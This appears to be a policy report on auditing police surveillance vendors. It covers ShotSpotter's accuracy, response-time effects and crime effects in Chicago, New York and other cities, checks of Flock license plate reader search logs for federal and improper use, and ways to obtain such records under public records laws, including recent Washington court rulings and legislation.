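The police objected to judging ShotSpotter by confirmed shootings. They said the count reflects only what officers find at the scene, and that later investigation may confirm more. That is reasonable, but they don't record those later confirmations, so nobody can tell how many there are. They said they were open to a better standard, but the auditors had not proposed one. They also worried that outsiders would misread the figures if the department published them. The two recommendations they accepted were to keep pressing the company about areas below 90% and to pay its invoices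 on time.

Officers spent 426.9 hours that month on alerts they did not confirm, equal to about 36 twelve-hour shifts if one officer went each time and 72 if two did. The police replied that officers already on patrol handle the alerts, so the city pays no extra overtime. But those officers could have been doing other work. Some of the time, though, went to real gunfire that left no trace, so not all of it was wasted.

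In the audit, 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings had no matching 911 call. This figure is less quoted than others but may be the most useful. It means ShotSpotter alerted police to roughly one confirmed shooting a day that they might not otherwise have learned of, or one for every 28 alerts.

### Chicago's 50,176 alerts

Chicago bought ShotSpotter in 2018 under a three-year, $33 million deal, piggybacking on a contract that Louisville, Kentucky, had negotiated. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the city's Office of Inspector General, counted 50,176 alerts that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Only 4,556 of them, or 9.1%, led to a report of a likely gun crime.

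The police recorded no outcome for another 8,346 alerts. Excluding them raises the rate to 10.9%. Even if all of them had produced evidence of a gun crime, the rate would have been only 26%. The watchdog complained that police "record-keeping practices are obstructing a meaningful analysis", according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS.

The inspector general also found that police documented stops after 1,056 of the alerts, involving 1,740 people, and recovered guns after 152. In other stop reports, officers mentioned how often ShotSpotter went off in the area rather than any particular alert, so some were treating a neighborhood's alert history as a reason for suspicion. A vendor's accuracy score doesn't measure this, so auditors should read a sample of stop reports as well as count alerts.

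Lawyers at the MacArthur Justice Center reached a similar result in a brief supporting Michael Williams, a defendant in a Chicago criminal case. SoundThinking commissioned a reply from the consultancy Edgeworth Economics (2022), which called it "baseless and misleading" to treat a missing police report as a measure of accuracy. Edgeworth also reviewed SoundThinking's claim of 97% accuracy, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

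Edgeworth is right about missing reports, but they can also inflate the 97% figure. *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*, VerBruggen's 2025 review for the Manhattan Institute think tank, explains that the figure is based on errors that clients reported. An officer who finds nothing and drives away may never report an error. New York police, who did classify each alert, called 5% unfounded, ten times the company's false-alert rate.

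Results from other cities suggest that the confirmation rate depends heavily on the police. VerBruggen collected most of these figures:

| City | What counted as evidence | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Indianapolis, 2022 trial of two vendors' systems | Physical evidence recovered | 8% |
| Chicago, 2020–21 | Report of a likely gun crime | 9% |
| New York, sampled months of 2022–23 | Confirmed shooting | 8% to 20% |
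| Houston, 2020–21 | Offense report | About 20% |
| Winston-Salem, North Carolina, from 2021 | Distinct evidence of gunfire | 43% |

Differences in definitions and in search effort each explain part of the gap. In some departments officers give the scene a cursory check, while in others they search it on foot, sometimes with dogs trained to find casings.

A city could narrow the uncertainty by sending an evidence team to a random sample of unconfirmed alerts. If the team found proof of gunfire at 30 of 100 of these scenes in New York, the minimum share of alerts that were real would rise from 13% to about 38%.

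### Detecting gunfire

A live-fire test avoids the problem of unconfirmed alerts because testers know how many shots they fired. According to VerBruggen, such tests found detection rates of 70% in St. Louis, 81% in Redwood City, California, 90% in Las Vegas and over 99% in Charleston, South Carolina. In Chicago, the newspaper South Side Weekly found that ShotSpotter missed about 20% of known outdoor gunfire within range, though some of those shots may have come from silenced or very small guns, which the system can't reliably detect.

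So ShotSpotter probably detects most outdoor gunfire. But these tests don't measure false alarms, so a city should test the system with fireworks as well as gunfire. It should also choose its own testers, because ShotSpotter employees who own part of the company wrote *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021), which reports on a test by Pittsburgh's police.

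Estimates of how much gunfire goes unreported need similar care. SoundThinking often cites a 2016 study by the economists Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac, who found that only 12% of gunfire prompts a 911 call. But they used ShotSpotter's own detections to measure gunfire. If half of those detections were fireworks, the share reported would be closer to 24%. The University of Michigan's *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (2026), a critical brief on Detroit, acknowledges that nobody has an estimate of the true number of shootings in the monitored neighborhoods.

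Doleac told the University of Virginia that there was "very good evidence that this technology detects gunfire", but asked whether it helped save lives, solve cases or reduce crime.

### Arriving sooner

In June 2023, New York's police took an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds to reach the scene of a ShotSpotter alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds to respond to a 911 call about outdoor gunfire, a difference of 1 minute 38 seconds. The difference had appeared to be about five minutes in public data, which compared ShotSpotter alerts with a broad group of urgent 911 calls that included burglaries.

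The police argued that the true gain is more than 1 minute 38 seconds, because timing for a 911 call starts only when someone phones. But timing for an alert also starts late, after SoundThinking has processed the sound and notified police, which took an average of 43 seconds. The true gain is therefore larger only if callers take longer than 43 seconds to phone, which nobody has measured.

Researchers elsewhere have mostly found gains of a similar size. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, a 2026 article by the company's chief executive, Ralph Clark, lists six studies. In Kansas City, alerts came 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same incident. In Durham, North Carolina, the median response time improved by 1.2 minutes more in the trial area than in the rest of the city. Milwaukee's results were mixed, and Pittsburgh's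 controller reported a gain of about five minutes. The company chose these studies, but the New York audit, which was critical of renewal, also suggests a gain.

Sending police to gunfire faster may delay their response to other calls. Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, studied 911 calls in Chicago that had nothing to do with gunfire. Because 12 of the city's 22 police districts got ShotSpotter at different times, they could compare how response times changed in districts with and without it. Once a district had the sensors, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%.

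In a longer draft, Topper and Ferrazares (2024) estimate delays for the most urgent calls of about one minute to dispatch and two minutes to arrival. Police were answering about 70 alerts a day, which took about 75 hours of officers' time. The delays were worse on days with fewer officers on duty, which is consistent with alerts keeping officers busy. About 45% of arrival times were missing, so the dispatch result is more reliable. The sensors were also introduced at around the same time as new police analysis centers, which makes the effects of the two harder to separate.

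Chicago dropped ShotSpotter in September 2024, which allowed researchers to test the effect of removing sensors. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, an online map published in May 2026, shows that in areas that lost their sensors, police reached urgent calls other than gunshots 4.2 minutes faster than before. Clark objected that the researchers had compared summer with winter, and that response times had also improved by two minutes in areas that never had sensors.

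Both criticisms are fair, but the project also compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, which removes the seasonal problem. Response times fell by 2.36 minutes where there had been sensors and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere, a difference of about a minute and a quarter. The project gives no margin of error, and the two sets of neighborhoods differ in many ways, but the result fits what Topper and Ferrazares found when the sensors were introduced. Clark also pointed out that the comparison doesn't cover people who were shot where nobody called 911.

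### Saving lives

The strongest evidence that ShotSpotter saves lives comes from the University of Chicago Crime Lab. Its researchers compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between police districts with and without sensors, because neighboring blocks tend to be similar in other respects. They published the results in a newspaper op-ed in September 2024, and the Crime Lab's *Researchers* (2024) page offers the code to anyone who wants to check them.

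A Chicago Tribune editorial, reprinted in Minneapolis's Star Tribune as *Keep ShotSpotter. New data from Chicago leaves no doubt* (2024), quotes the main figures. Once ShotSpotter was running, the share of shooting victims who died was about 4 percentage points lower in the covered areas. The overall rate was 17%. The covered areas had 2,124 shootings in 2023, and 4% of that is about 85 lives a year.

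The researchers cautioned that there was "roughly speaking, a 3-in-4 chance" of this benefit. Researchers usually want odds nearer 19 in 20 before they treat a result as established. According to the editorial's headline, there was no doubt. In the main text of his article, Clark wrote that ShotSpotter "directly contributes" to saving about 85 victims a year, and he gave the odds only in an attached exhibit. The estimate of 85 also seems high for a time saving of a minute or two, unless nobody had called 911 for many of those victims.

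A city shouldn't ignore a 3-in-4 chance of saving so many people. If the system costs $10 million a year, as the editorial assumed, saving 85 lives would cost about $118,000 per life. If the true effect were a tenth as large, the cost would be about $1.2 million per life. The calculation must also include possible harm to other patients. In their draft, Topper and Ferrazares found that ShotSpotter delayed police dispatches to medical emergencies by nearly a minute, which could delay care because ambulance crews sometimes wait for police before they enter a scene.

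### Reducing crime

Most researchers have found no fall in gun violence. *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024) compared districts that had sensors with a weighted blend of other areas chosen to resemble them, for each of 11 phases of the rollout. Police recovered more guns after the sensors arrived, but fatal and non-fatal shootings did not change. Piza told Northeastern University that shootings in Chicago and Kansas City were also no more likely to be solved.

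*Shootings, seizures, and speed* (Boehme, Olson and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favorable result in Columbia, South Carolina, a much smaller city. The study compared weekly figures for areas with and without sensors.

| Place | Effect on violence | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | No change in shootings | More guns recovered |
| St. Louis | No significant fall in crime | 30% fewer 911 calls about gunfire; 80% more police responses to reported gunfire |
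| 68 large US counties, 1999–2016 | No significant change in gun homicides | No significant change in arrests |
| Columbia, South Carolina | Fewer non-fatal shootings | More detected shootings; more guns seized |
| Winston-Salem, North Carolina | 24% fewer aggravated assaults and homicides | Faster dispatch |

The county study could miss a local benefit, because sensors usually cover only part of a county. The Winston-Salem figure comes from SoundThinking's summary of a study by researchers at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville. VerBruggen adds that many of the studies have wide margins of error, so they can't rule out a small benefit that is still worth the money. ShotSpotter therefore doesn't seem to reduce crime by a large amount, though a small reduction remains possible.

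Gunshot injuries and deaths are better measures for auditors than recorded gunfire, because hospitals and police usually learn of them with or without sensors. Recorded gunfire rose in Columbia after the sensors arrived, which Boehme and colleagues attribute to better detection rather than more shooting.

### Chicago turns the sensors off

Mayor Brandon Johnson campaigned on a promise to end Chicago's ShotSpotter contract. According to Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*, he considered the system unreliable and prone to human error, and thought it had played a pivotal role in a police killing. In September 2024, the city council voted to extend the service days before it was due to end. Johnson promised a veto, and the sensors were switched off that month.

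The UChicago Justice Project reports that homicides in areas that had lost their sensors were 32.1% lower in the first nine months of 2025 than a year earlier. This is good evidence against predictions that violence would surge, but it doesn't show that ShotSpotter was useless.

The number of homicides depends on how many people are shot and how many of them die, so it can fall even if removing gunshot sensors causes a larger share of victims to die. Suppose an area has 1,000 shooting victims in a year and 17% die, for 170 deaths. The next year, after the city removes its sensors, 21% of victims die, but the number shot falls to 600 for unrelated reasons. Deaths fall 26%, to 126. If the sensors would have kept the death rate at 17%, leaving them in place would have resulted in 102 deaths, 24 fewer.

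Chicago had other reasons to expect less violence. Police were concentrating on crime hotspots, and governments had increased spending on violence prevention. Homicides fell by 63% in areas where Peacekeepers, trained outreach workers, were active. These areas may overlap with those that lost sensors, so the project's figures can't separate the causes.

SoundThinking similarly argues in ShotSpotter's *Chicago's Recent Crime Trends* that without a control group, nobody can know whether crime would have fallen further with the sensors on. It adds that removing the sensors reduces the number of recorded incidents. That is true of gunfire that nobody reports, but it can't explain a fall in homicides.

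A better test would repeat the Crime Lab's comparison. If ShotSpotter was saving lives, the share of victims who die should have risen after September 2024 on the side of each boundary that lost its sensors, relative to the other side.

Chicago has not settled whether it wants a replacement for ShotSpotter. *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department* (ABC7 Chicago, June 2026) reported that the mayor's allies on the council doubted the need for any gunshot detection, although his office supported the search. On November 18, the council gave the city's chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

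### New York renews

New York's auditors had advised the police not to renew the contract in December 2024 without a fuller evaluation. With almost six months left on the contract, the police refused, saying that non-renewal "may endanger the public" and that they could not finish an evaluation in time.

The dispute returned to the comptroller because New York City contracts must be registered with his office. In February 2025, Lander declined to register the renewal (New York City Comptroller, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, 2025). The original contract limited the renewal to three years, but the police and SoundThinking had added an optional fourth year at a higher price. Lander's office said the audit played no part in the decision, because it can reject a contract only on procedural grounds.

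SoundThinking replied that the police had asked for the extra year and that the problem was an easily fixed technicality. It also denied that its contract lacked penalties for poor performance. The two sides were partly discussing different failures, since the contract penalizes missed gunfire but not false alerts.

On February 18, less than two weeks after Lander's announcement, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. The comptroller could show that the performance target was weak, but he had no power to make the police change it.

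Other cities have also made decisions that don't closely match the evidence. Phoenix renewed a $6 million gunshot detection contract in December 2026, although Buchanan (2026) reports in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* that there is limited data to show the technology is effective. Durham and Winston-Salem both stopped using ShotSpotter, although researchers had found some of the clearest benefits there.

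## Checking who searches the data a vendor holds

Even an accurate license plate reader can cause harm if officers search its records for the wrong reasons, so a city has to check the searches as well as the cameras. It does this mainly through the access log, which records who searched the system, when, and for what stated reason. Flock's logs have received the most scrutiny. The company has more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, according to *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a Washington Post investigation carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

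### How police search another city's cameras

Flock stores each agency's images in a separate database. The agency can give another agency direct access, or it can join a statewide or national lookup, in which one search covers every participating database. A department can use these lookups only if it opens its own database to all the other users, according to the local news site Signal Cleveland. So a department that wants to trace a stolen car across state lines must let thousands of others search its images. On January 1, 2025, 5,438 searches included Boulder's system, according to Boulder Reporting Lab (2025).

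| Setting | Effect | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sharing | One named agency can search the city's cameras | City |
| Statewide or national lookup | Every participating agency can search them | City joins or leaves; Flock decides which kinds of agency can take part |
| Keyword filter | Blocks searches whose stated reason contains certain terms, such as "immigration" | City can have it switched on; Flock builds and runs it |
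| Offense filter, announced in August 2026 | Outside agencies can search only for offenses the city accepts | City |

Flock Safety states in *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* that customers control access and that sharing with federal agencies is off by default. But officials may not know their own settings. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, points out in Security Management's *Clocking Flock* that broad sharing is the default on some platforms, and mentions a chief who said he had not known that his department had joined the national lookup.

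### Federal access in 2025

In May 2025, a log from the police in Danville, Illinois, showed how immigration authorities were using the network without a contract. The log listed searches by departments across the country. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* counted more than 4,000 lookups that local and state police had run for federal agencies, as informal favors, or with a possible immigration purpose.

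These numbers count searches whether or not they found the car. Most databases in a national search will never have recorded the car, and the log doesn't show which ones returned a result. In February 2025, Boulder's police chief assured the council that city policy prohibited using its data for immigration enforcement. Officials later acknowledged that they couldn't know whether outside agencies were complying, and the police kept no list of which agencies had used the data. Boulder left the national lookup that June. Denver had left in April, and its records for 2024 and 2025 show nearly 1,400 searches related to immigration or to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to The Colorado Sun (2026).

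Both cities kept sharing data within Colorado, which left federal agencies another way to search it. Boulder Reporting Lab reports that police in Loveland, Colorado, had given the federal firearms bureau access to their Flock account for ICE-related searches. In response, Denver stopped sharing its data with Loveland.

Loveland was also sharing its cameras directly with the US Border Patrol. When the television station 9NEWS revealed this in August 2025, Flock described it as a "1-to-1 sharing relationship" and denied that Border Patrol was on the national network, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Loveland Police sharing access to license plate reader data with Border Patrol*. Data from three police departments soon suggested that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Border Patrol's parent agency, had regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, according to 404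 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. One department said it had not realized it was sharing data with CBP.

In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Flock's chief executive, Langley (2025), admitted that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate. Flock had run pilots with CBP and with Homeland Security Investigations, a division of ICE, to combat human trafficking and fentanyl distribution. Langley paused the pilots and promised to label federal users clearly and keep them out of the statewide and national lookups. He also conceded that Flock had not created "distinct permissions" for federal users. That weakens the claim that access was purely a local decision, since a city can't easily refuse federal users if its settings don't distinguish them from others.

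Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias found the CBP pilot by auditing a sample of 12 local agencies. He concluded that Flock had broken state law and ordered it to end CBP's access. His office said that Flock's leadership had been unaware of the pilot, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*. ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out* reported that the company's chief legal officer blamed a communication error. A week later the audit found that police in Forest Park had shared data with CBP, so auditors need to check the city's conduct as well as the vendor's.

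State attorneys general can act only where the law gives them grounds to. Idaho's attorney general reviewed the case of a sheriff who had repeatedly searched for his wife's car, but said he could not prosecute because misusing a plate reader is not a separate crime there. Research by New York University's Policing Project, cited in the Post's investigation, found that 13 states require police to audit plate reader searches. At least eight make misuse a crime.

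Local officers can search the network on behalf of federal agencies that have no access to it. According to the ACLU, a sheriff's office in Warren County, Virginia, confirmed that it ran immigration searches because federal agents asked. After Flock's reforms, 404 Media found that Florida's wildlife police were running searches for ICE.

### Cleveland's dispute

Cleveland's $250,000-a-year Flock contract was due to expire at the end of June 2026. That month, Signal Cleveland published an analysis of nearly 8 million searches of the city's cameras, mostly from January to mid-May. Cleveland's own police had run about 1% of the searches, while police in Houston and Dallas had run 9%.

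The city said it had blocked immigration-related searches since November 2025, yet the first log it released contained 168 searches whose stated reason included "immigration". A second copy of the log contained none. The city and Flock explained that a network of fire and ambulance drones had been connected to the plate reader network, and that no images had reached outside agencies. That may be true, but it doesn't account for 12 searches that a South Carolina sheriff's office labeled "ICE STORM", which the filter should have caught. Flock's spokesman could not immediately explain them. The ACLU of Ohio also warned that officers can get around the filter by entering a vague reason such as "other".

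By mid-July, the police chief had disabled searches by all outside agencies. On July 15 the council approved six more months instead of a year, according to a later Signal Cleveland report. It also ended a regional intelligence center's access, barred Flock from disclosing the city's data without a search warrant, and required quarterly reports on police use. The council was due to vote December 7 on a deal with Flock's competitor Axon that included new safeguards (Lewis (2026), in *Cleveland nears deal for new license plate cameras with guardrails*). The city would still need audits if it changed vendors. The Post found 50 officers whom authorities had accused of misusing plate readers, and four of them had used other companies' systems.

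Columbus police have estimated how much sharing settings affect immigration-related searches of the city's data. They audited 19.6 million searches made since November 2023 and identified 15,577 as immigration-related, according to Matter News. The department has since added a keyword filter, left the national and statewide lookups, and stopped sharing with agencies that have agreements to enforce immigration law. In WYSU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026), a deputy chief estimated that the total would have been about 300 if these changes had been in place from the start. The estimate is the department's own and relies on officers having given honest reasons for their searches, but most of the reduction probably doesn't, because an agency without access can't search at all.

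Police use shared data to follow theft rings and fleeing suspects across city and state lines, and closing a database to outside agencies makes that harder. A city can keep some of the benefit through direct agreements with neighboring departments, and it can realistically review a few dozen partners.

### Flock's new rules

In August 2026 Flock announced that several optional safeguards would become compulsory for police by the end of the year (Langley, 2026, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*). Police will have to enter a case code for every search, except in emergencies, and use Audit Assistance, a tool that flags unusual activity to an administrator. Flock will also suspend users whose searches look abnormal until someone reviews them. The default time for keeping images will fall from 30 days to seven, but existing customers will keep their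 current periods.

Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a law firm that sues over plate readers, called the changes "window dressing" because police officers still decide whom to search for. He wants police to get a warrant from a judge before they search (Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*). Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia, told the Post that warrants could delay the response to urgent threats. An exception for emergencies would address much of his objection, but warrants would still add work in routine cases. Without warrants, a city depends on catching misuse after a search has been made.

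The known cases involve fifty officers, few compared with Flock's 140,000 active users. An investor in Flock dismissed the number of cases as "infinitesimally small," but these are only the cases that were caught, and many departments hardly check.

### An audit of the log

1. Obtain the full log. The auditor needs two sets of records: searches by the city's own officers, and searches of the city's cameras by anyone else. Both should include user names and plate numbers, which the city can remove before publication. The auditor should look for missing dates and compare copies. Cleveland's log had an unexplained four-day gap, and the second copy omitted officers' names that had appeared in the first. The city attributed this to a change by Flock, which said it redacted only the names of outside officers.

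2. Check that each search has a case number and a usable reason. A reason is usable if a stranger could match it to a police file, which rules out "investigation". In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and fewer than 3% were linked to a criminal case, according to the Post.

3. Compare a random sample with the case files. The auditor should confirm that the case exists, that the officer was working on it and that the plate is relevant to it. For outside searches, the city has to ask the other agency for proof, and it can cut off agencies that refuse.

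4. List the outside agencies. The auditor should compare every agency in the log with those the city meant to approve, and save a dated copy of the sharing settings. Any federal agency, or any agency that enforces immigration law under an agreement with ICE, needs a separate check if city policy restricts such use.

5. Look for repeated searches of one plate. Sorting by officer and plate shows who keeps returning to the same car. Searches at night, off duty or for a relative's car deserve particular attention.

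6. Report to the council. The report should give the number of searches, the share without a case number, the sample's results, the agencies removed and any discipline. Atstupenas advises police chiefs to disclose how misuse came to light, even if a reporter found it first.

### How many searches to check

If 1% of 10,000 searches are improper, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no improper searches. For a random sample of 300, the chance is about 5%.

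An auditor who finds nothing wrong in a random sample of 300 out of 10,000 searches can be fairly confident that less than 1% are improper, but that could still mean dozens of improper searches. If only 10 of the 10,000 were improper, the auditor would have to check about 2,600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Random sampling is especially poor at catching a stalker. In Columbus, one officer allegedly searched for the same plate 272 times between November 2023 and December 2024, according to Columbus Navigator's *Columbus Suspends Flock Camera Use After Officer Allegedly Tracked One Vehicle*. If the department ran 200,000 searches in that time, a random sample of 300 would miss all 272 about two times in three. Even if the sample included one, that search might look ordinary by itself. Sorting the full log by plate would reveal the repeated searches, so an audit needs both sorting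 and random sampling.

### What a log can't show

A log records the reason an officer typed, which may be false. Prosecutors allege that a Milwaukee officer searched 179 times for a woman he was dating and her former partner, and gave the reason as "investigation" each time. Mandatory case codes will make such lies easier to detect, but an officer can still enter the number of a real, unrelated case, and a reviewer would have to check the case file to find out.

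Shared accounts hide who ran a search. When a federal agent uses a local officer's login, as has happened at least once, the log records a local search. Flock began requiring a second login step in August 2026, which makes casual sharing harder, but an officer can still pass on the code or run the search for someone else and read out the results.

Access by the vendor's own staff may not appear either, because an engineer who can open the database directly might leave traces only in the company's internal records. The contract should require the vendor to log its employees' access and give that log to the auditor.

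Officers can also follow a car through watchlist alerts without searching for it again. In Florida, a deputy allegedly used another company's system this way to find and stop a young actress. An auditor should ask for the history of both watchlist entries and searches.

### Police, outside auditors and the public

Police reviewers have the best information because they can see plates, officers' shifts and case files. In Savannah, Georgia, the police department learned of misuse through Flock's audit tool and fired six employees in August 2026. In Columbus, however, the police audit did not flag an officer's repeated searches, which came to light through a USA Today database, according to WYSU's *Ginther suspends Columbus' use of Flock license plate cameras* (2026). The audit's published findings were about immigration, so reviewers may not have been looking for stalking. Mayor Andrew Ginther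 suspended the cameras and called for regular third-party reviews.

A police department's review of its own searches is weakest when the suspect runs the department. In Braselton, Georgia, state agents arrested the police chief, who had looked up the license plates of his former girlfriend and her daughter roughly 600 times. He died before trial.

An outside auditor is more independent but may check only the paperwork. Austin's city auditor reviewed the police department's own quarterly audits and found them generally accurate, apart from some missing or late data (City of Austin Office of the City Auditor, *APD License Plate Reader Audit Report*, 2025). Yet The Austin Chronicle reported that in two quarters of the license plate reader trial, more than 20% of searches had neither a case number nor a clear permitted reason. An auditor should therefore check the searches themselves and have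 a legal right to see the case files.

Journalists and residents have found cases that police missed. The Milwaukee case began when one of the people being tracked looked up her plate on Have I Been Flocked, a website that compiles public logs, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*. In Florida, TCPalm reporters noticed odd patterns in audit data, and a deputy was later arrested (Institute for Justice, 2026). But outsiders can't see case files, so they may mistake a long investigation for stalking. A public log with plate numbers can also tip off a suspect or expose a victim.

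A city could reduce that risk by replacing each plate in the published log with a code that is the same every time the plate appears. Anyone could then spot 272 searches for one car without learning whose it was. Drivers would still have to ask the city whether officers had searched for their cars, as they must for the camera images.

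## Getting records out of a vendor's system

Anyone can ask a city for its access logs, contracts and camera images under a public records law. Every American state has one, and some have a separate law for police files. Colorado's is the Colorado Criminal Justice Records Act. Most public records laws date from when cities kept their records in their own offices. When a vendor keeps the records, the city may reply that it doesn't have them or that its contract forbids releasing them.

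*Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018) describes the best-known early test, in which Brauneis and Goodman sent records requests to 42 agencies. They attributed the meager results to agencies keeping few records of how the programs worked, agencies not insisting that vendors disclose more, and vendors claiming trade secrecy. Requesters can challenge a secrecy claim, but they can't obtain a test report if nobody wrote one.

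In 2025, The Herald in Everett, Washington, asked seven cities in the area for their Flock network audits, the logs of every search of a city's cameras. Five provided them, according to the paper's *Judge denies request to exempt Flock footage from Public Records Act* (2025). Arlington and Everett refused, saying the logs weren't their records because they had never opened them. All seven cities are subject to the same state law, so a refusal may reflect one city's reading of it, and sending the same request to several cities is worthwhile.

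### What to request, and from whom

The request should go to the city even if the vendor has the record. A Flock spokesman told the Camas-Washougal Post-Record that the company does not disclose customers' contracts or camera locations. The city clerk often has the contract, the finance office has the invoices and the police have the rest.

| Record | What it can show | What to specify |
|---|---|---|
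| Contract and amendments | Who owns the data and what the vendor must report | Exhibits, order forms and any online terms |
| Invoices | The real price, and whether the vendor ever paid a penalty | Credits as well as charges |
| Performance reports | Missed targets, false alerts and breakdowns | Raw counts, and emails explaining bad months |
| Sharing settings | Which agencies can search the system | Agencies that supply data as well as those that receive it |
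| Access logs | Who searched, when and why | Searches by the city's officers and by outsiders, in a spreadsheet |
| Images or audio | What the system recorded | One place and a short period, or the requester's own plate |

A records request to police in Bow Mar, Colorado, published as MuckRock's *FLOCK (Bow Mar Police Department)*, usefully extends to agreements that give police access to systems owned by homeowner associations, businesses or individuals. The requester also told the department that Flock had offered to help staff find the records, which makes it harder for staff to claim they don't know how to use the software.

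Images need a separate request, so that a dispute over them doesn't delay the release of the contract. That request should ask the city to save matching images immediately, because the system will soon delete them.

Most refusals take one of six forms.

| The city's reason | A possible reply |
|---|---|
| We don't have the record | Cite the contract's ownership clause and ask the city to get the record from the vendor |
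| We would have to create a new record | Ask only for existing images or log entries, with no analysis |
| Our contract forbids it | Ask which exemption in the records law applies |
| It is investigative or security information | Ask for material unconnected to any case, with sensitive parts removed |
| It is a trade secret | Ask the vendor to identify the secret, and request the rest |
| The request is too large | Offer a shorter period, fewer cameras or a random sample |

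Police sometimes interpret the security exemption very broadly. In an exchange published as MuckRock's *Boulder Flock ALPRs*, Boulder police refused to give the exact locations of their cameras, although the cameras stand in plain view and Boulder County District Court has since named three of the intersections. They also charged $30 an hour after the first hour, so a requester should ask for an estimate before agreeing to a broad search. The EFF cites a 2017 case in which the California Supreme Court agreed that license plate data on millions of law-abiding drivers are not "investigative records".

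### Images that no officer has looked at

The most litigated question is whether a city possesses an image stored on a vendor's server. Much of the litigation involves Jose Rodriguez, a tattoo artist who was disturbed by the cameras appearing in Walla Walla, Washington. The Spokesman-Review reports that he requested images and data from about 50 agencies. GeekWire's *Washington state cities turn off license plate reader cameras amid ruling* reports that he sued 10 cities that did not provide them.

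Rodriguez asked Stanwood for one hour of Flock images and Sedro-Woolley for half an hour. Police had not searched for any of these images. In July 2025 the two cities asked Skagit County Superior Court to declare that Flock images become public records only when an agency downloads them. They argued that running a search just to answer a request would create a record that did not already exist.

Washington's public records law covers information that an agency has "prepared, owned, used, or retained". On November 6, 2025, Judge Elizabeth Neidzwski ruled that images from Flock cameras met this definition. Her order, quoted in 404 Media's *Judge Rules Flock Surveillance Images Are Public Records That Can Be Requested*, states that an agency "does not have to possess a record" for the law to apply. The cities had paid for the images, which the cameras took for police to search. She accepted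 that releasing them had "serious privacy implications" but found that the exemption for intelligence information did not apply, because the images belonged to no particular investigation.

The EFF found a clause in Sedro-Woolley's contract that gave the city all rights to its data, including the footage, which undermined the city's case. The EFF also warned that if the cities had won, police could have kept any record from the public by storing it with a company.

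Two other counties' courts considered the same question within four months.

| Washington court | Date | Ruling on Flock images that police have not retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Skagit County | November 2025 | Public records |
| Pierce County | December 2025 | "Transitory", so exempt |
| Snohomish County | February 2026 | Public records |

In the Snohomish County case, Everett's lawyer, Ramsey Ramerman, argued against disclosure on the grounds that police can search many databases without making everything in them a city record. According to The Herald's *Snohomish County judge rules Flock camera footage is public record* (2026), Judge Joseph Wilson replied that these cameras stood where the city had directed, to do the city's business.

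That reasoning suggests a workable test, under which images that a city commissions are its records wherever they are stored, but the contents of a commercial database that an officer can only consult are not. Everett would then have to answer requests for images from its own cameras, but probably not for images from another city's cameras that its officers can search.

None of these rulings settled the law. Superior court decisions bind only the parties, according to *PRA 2025* by MRSC, a nonprofit that advises Washington's local governments. The Herald's *Stanwood, Sedro-Woolley appeal Flock public records decision* reports that both cities appealed.

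Rodriguez did not get the pictures either. He told 404 Media that both cities had let the system delete them while their lawyers reviewed his requests.

The day after the Snohomish ruling, Everett's mayor paused the city's cameras, saying that the city might have to produce "millions of images" (The Herald's *Everett temporarily pauses Flock camera network*). Rodriguez had told Everett that he would sue for $100 per day for each image, The Herald reported. At that rate, withholding 1,000 images for 30 days would cost $3 million. The city settled for $25,000 in June 2026 (The Herald's *Everett settles Flock records case for $25K*, 2026).

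### The Driver Privacy Act

By then the legislature had passed the Driver Privacy Act (SB 6002). It took effect the day Governor Bob Ferguson signed it, March 30, 2026. Cities had wanted clear rules because they feared that stalkers or federal immigration agents could use records requests to get license plate data, according to *A busy, nontraditional year for open government legislation* (2026) by AWC, the state's association of cities.

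The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) exempts all data that plate readers collect, including photographs, plate numbers, times and places, from the public records law. Researchers may use the data for genuine research if it doesn't identify individuals. The exemption gives drivers no right to see pictures of their own cars. Anyone who willfully shares data in violation of the act commits a gross misdemeanor, which gives a cautious records clerk a strong reason to refuse requests.

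Access logs remain open to the public. Each agency must keep them for two years, and they must show who searched, when, for what purpose and under which case number. The agency must also obtain any logs the vendor holds, so a city can no longer refuse a request, as Arlington and Everett did, on the ground that it never opened the logs. Before releasing a log, the agency must partly redact plate numbers.

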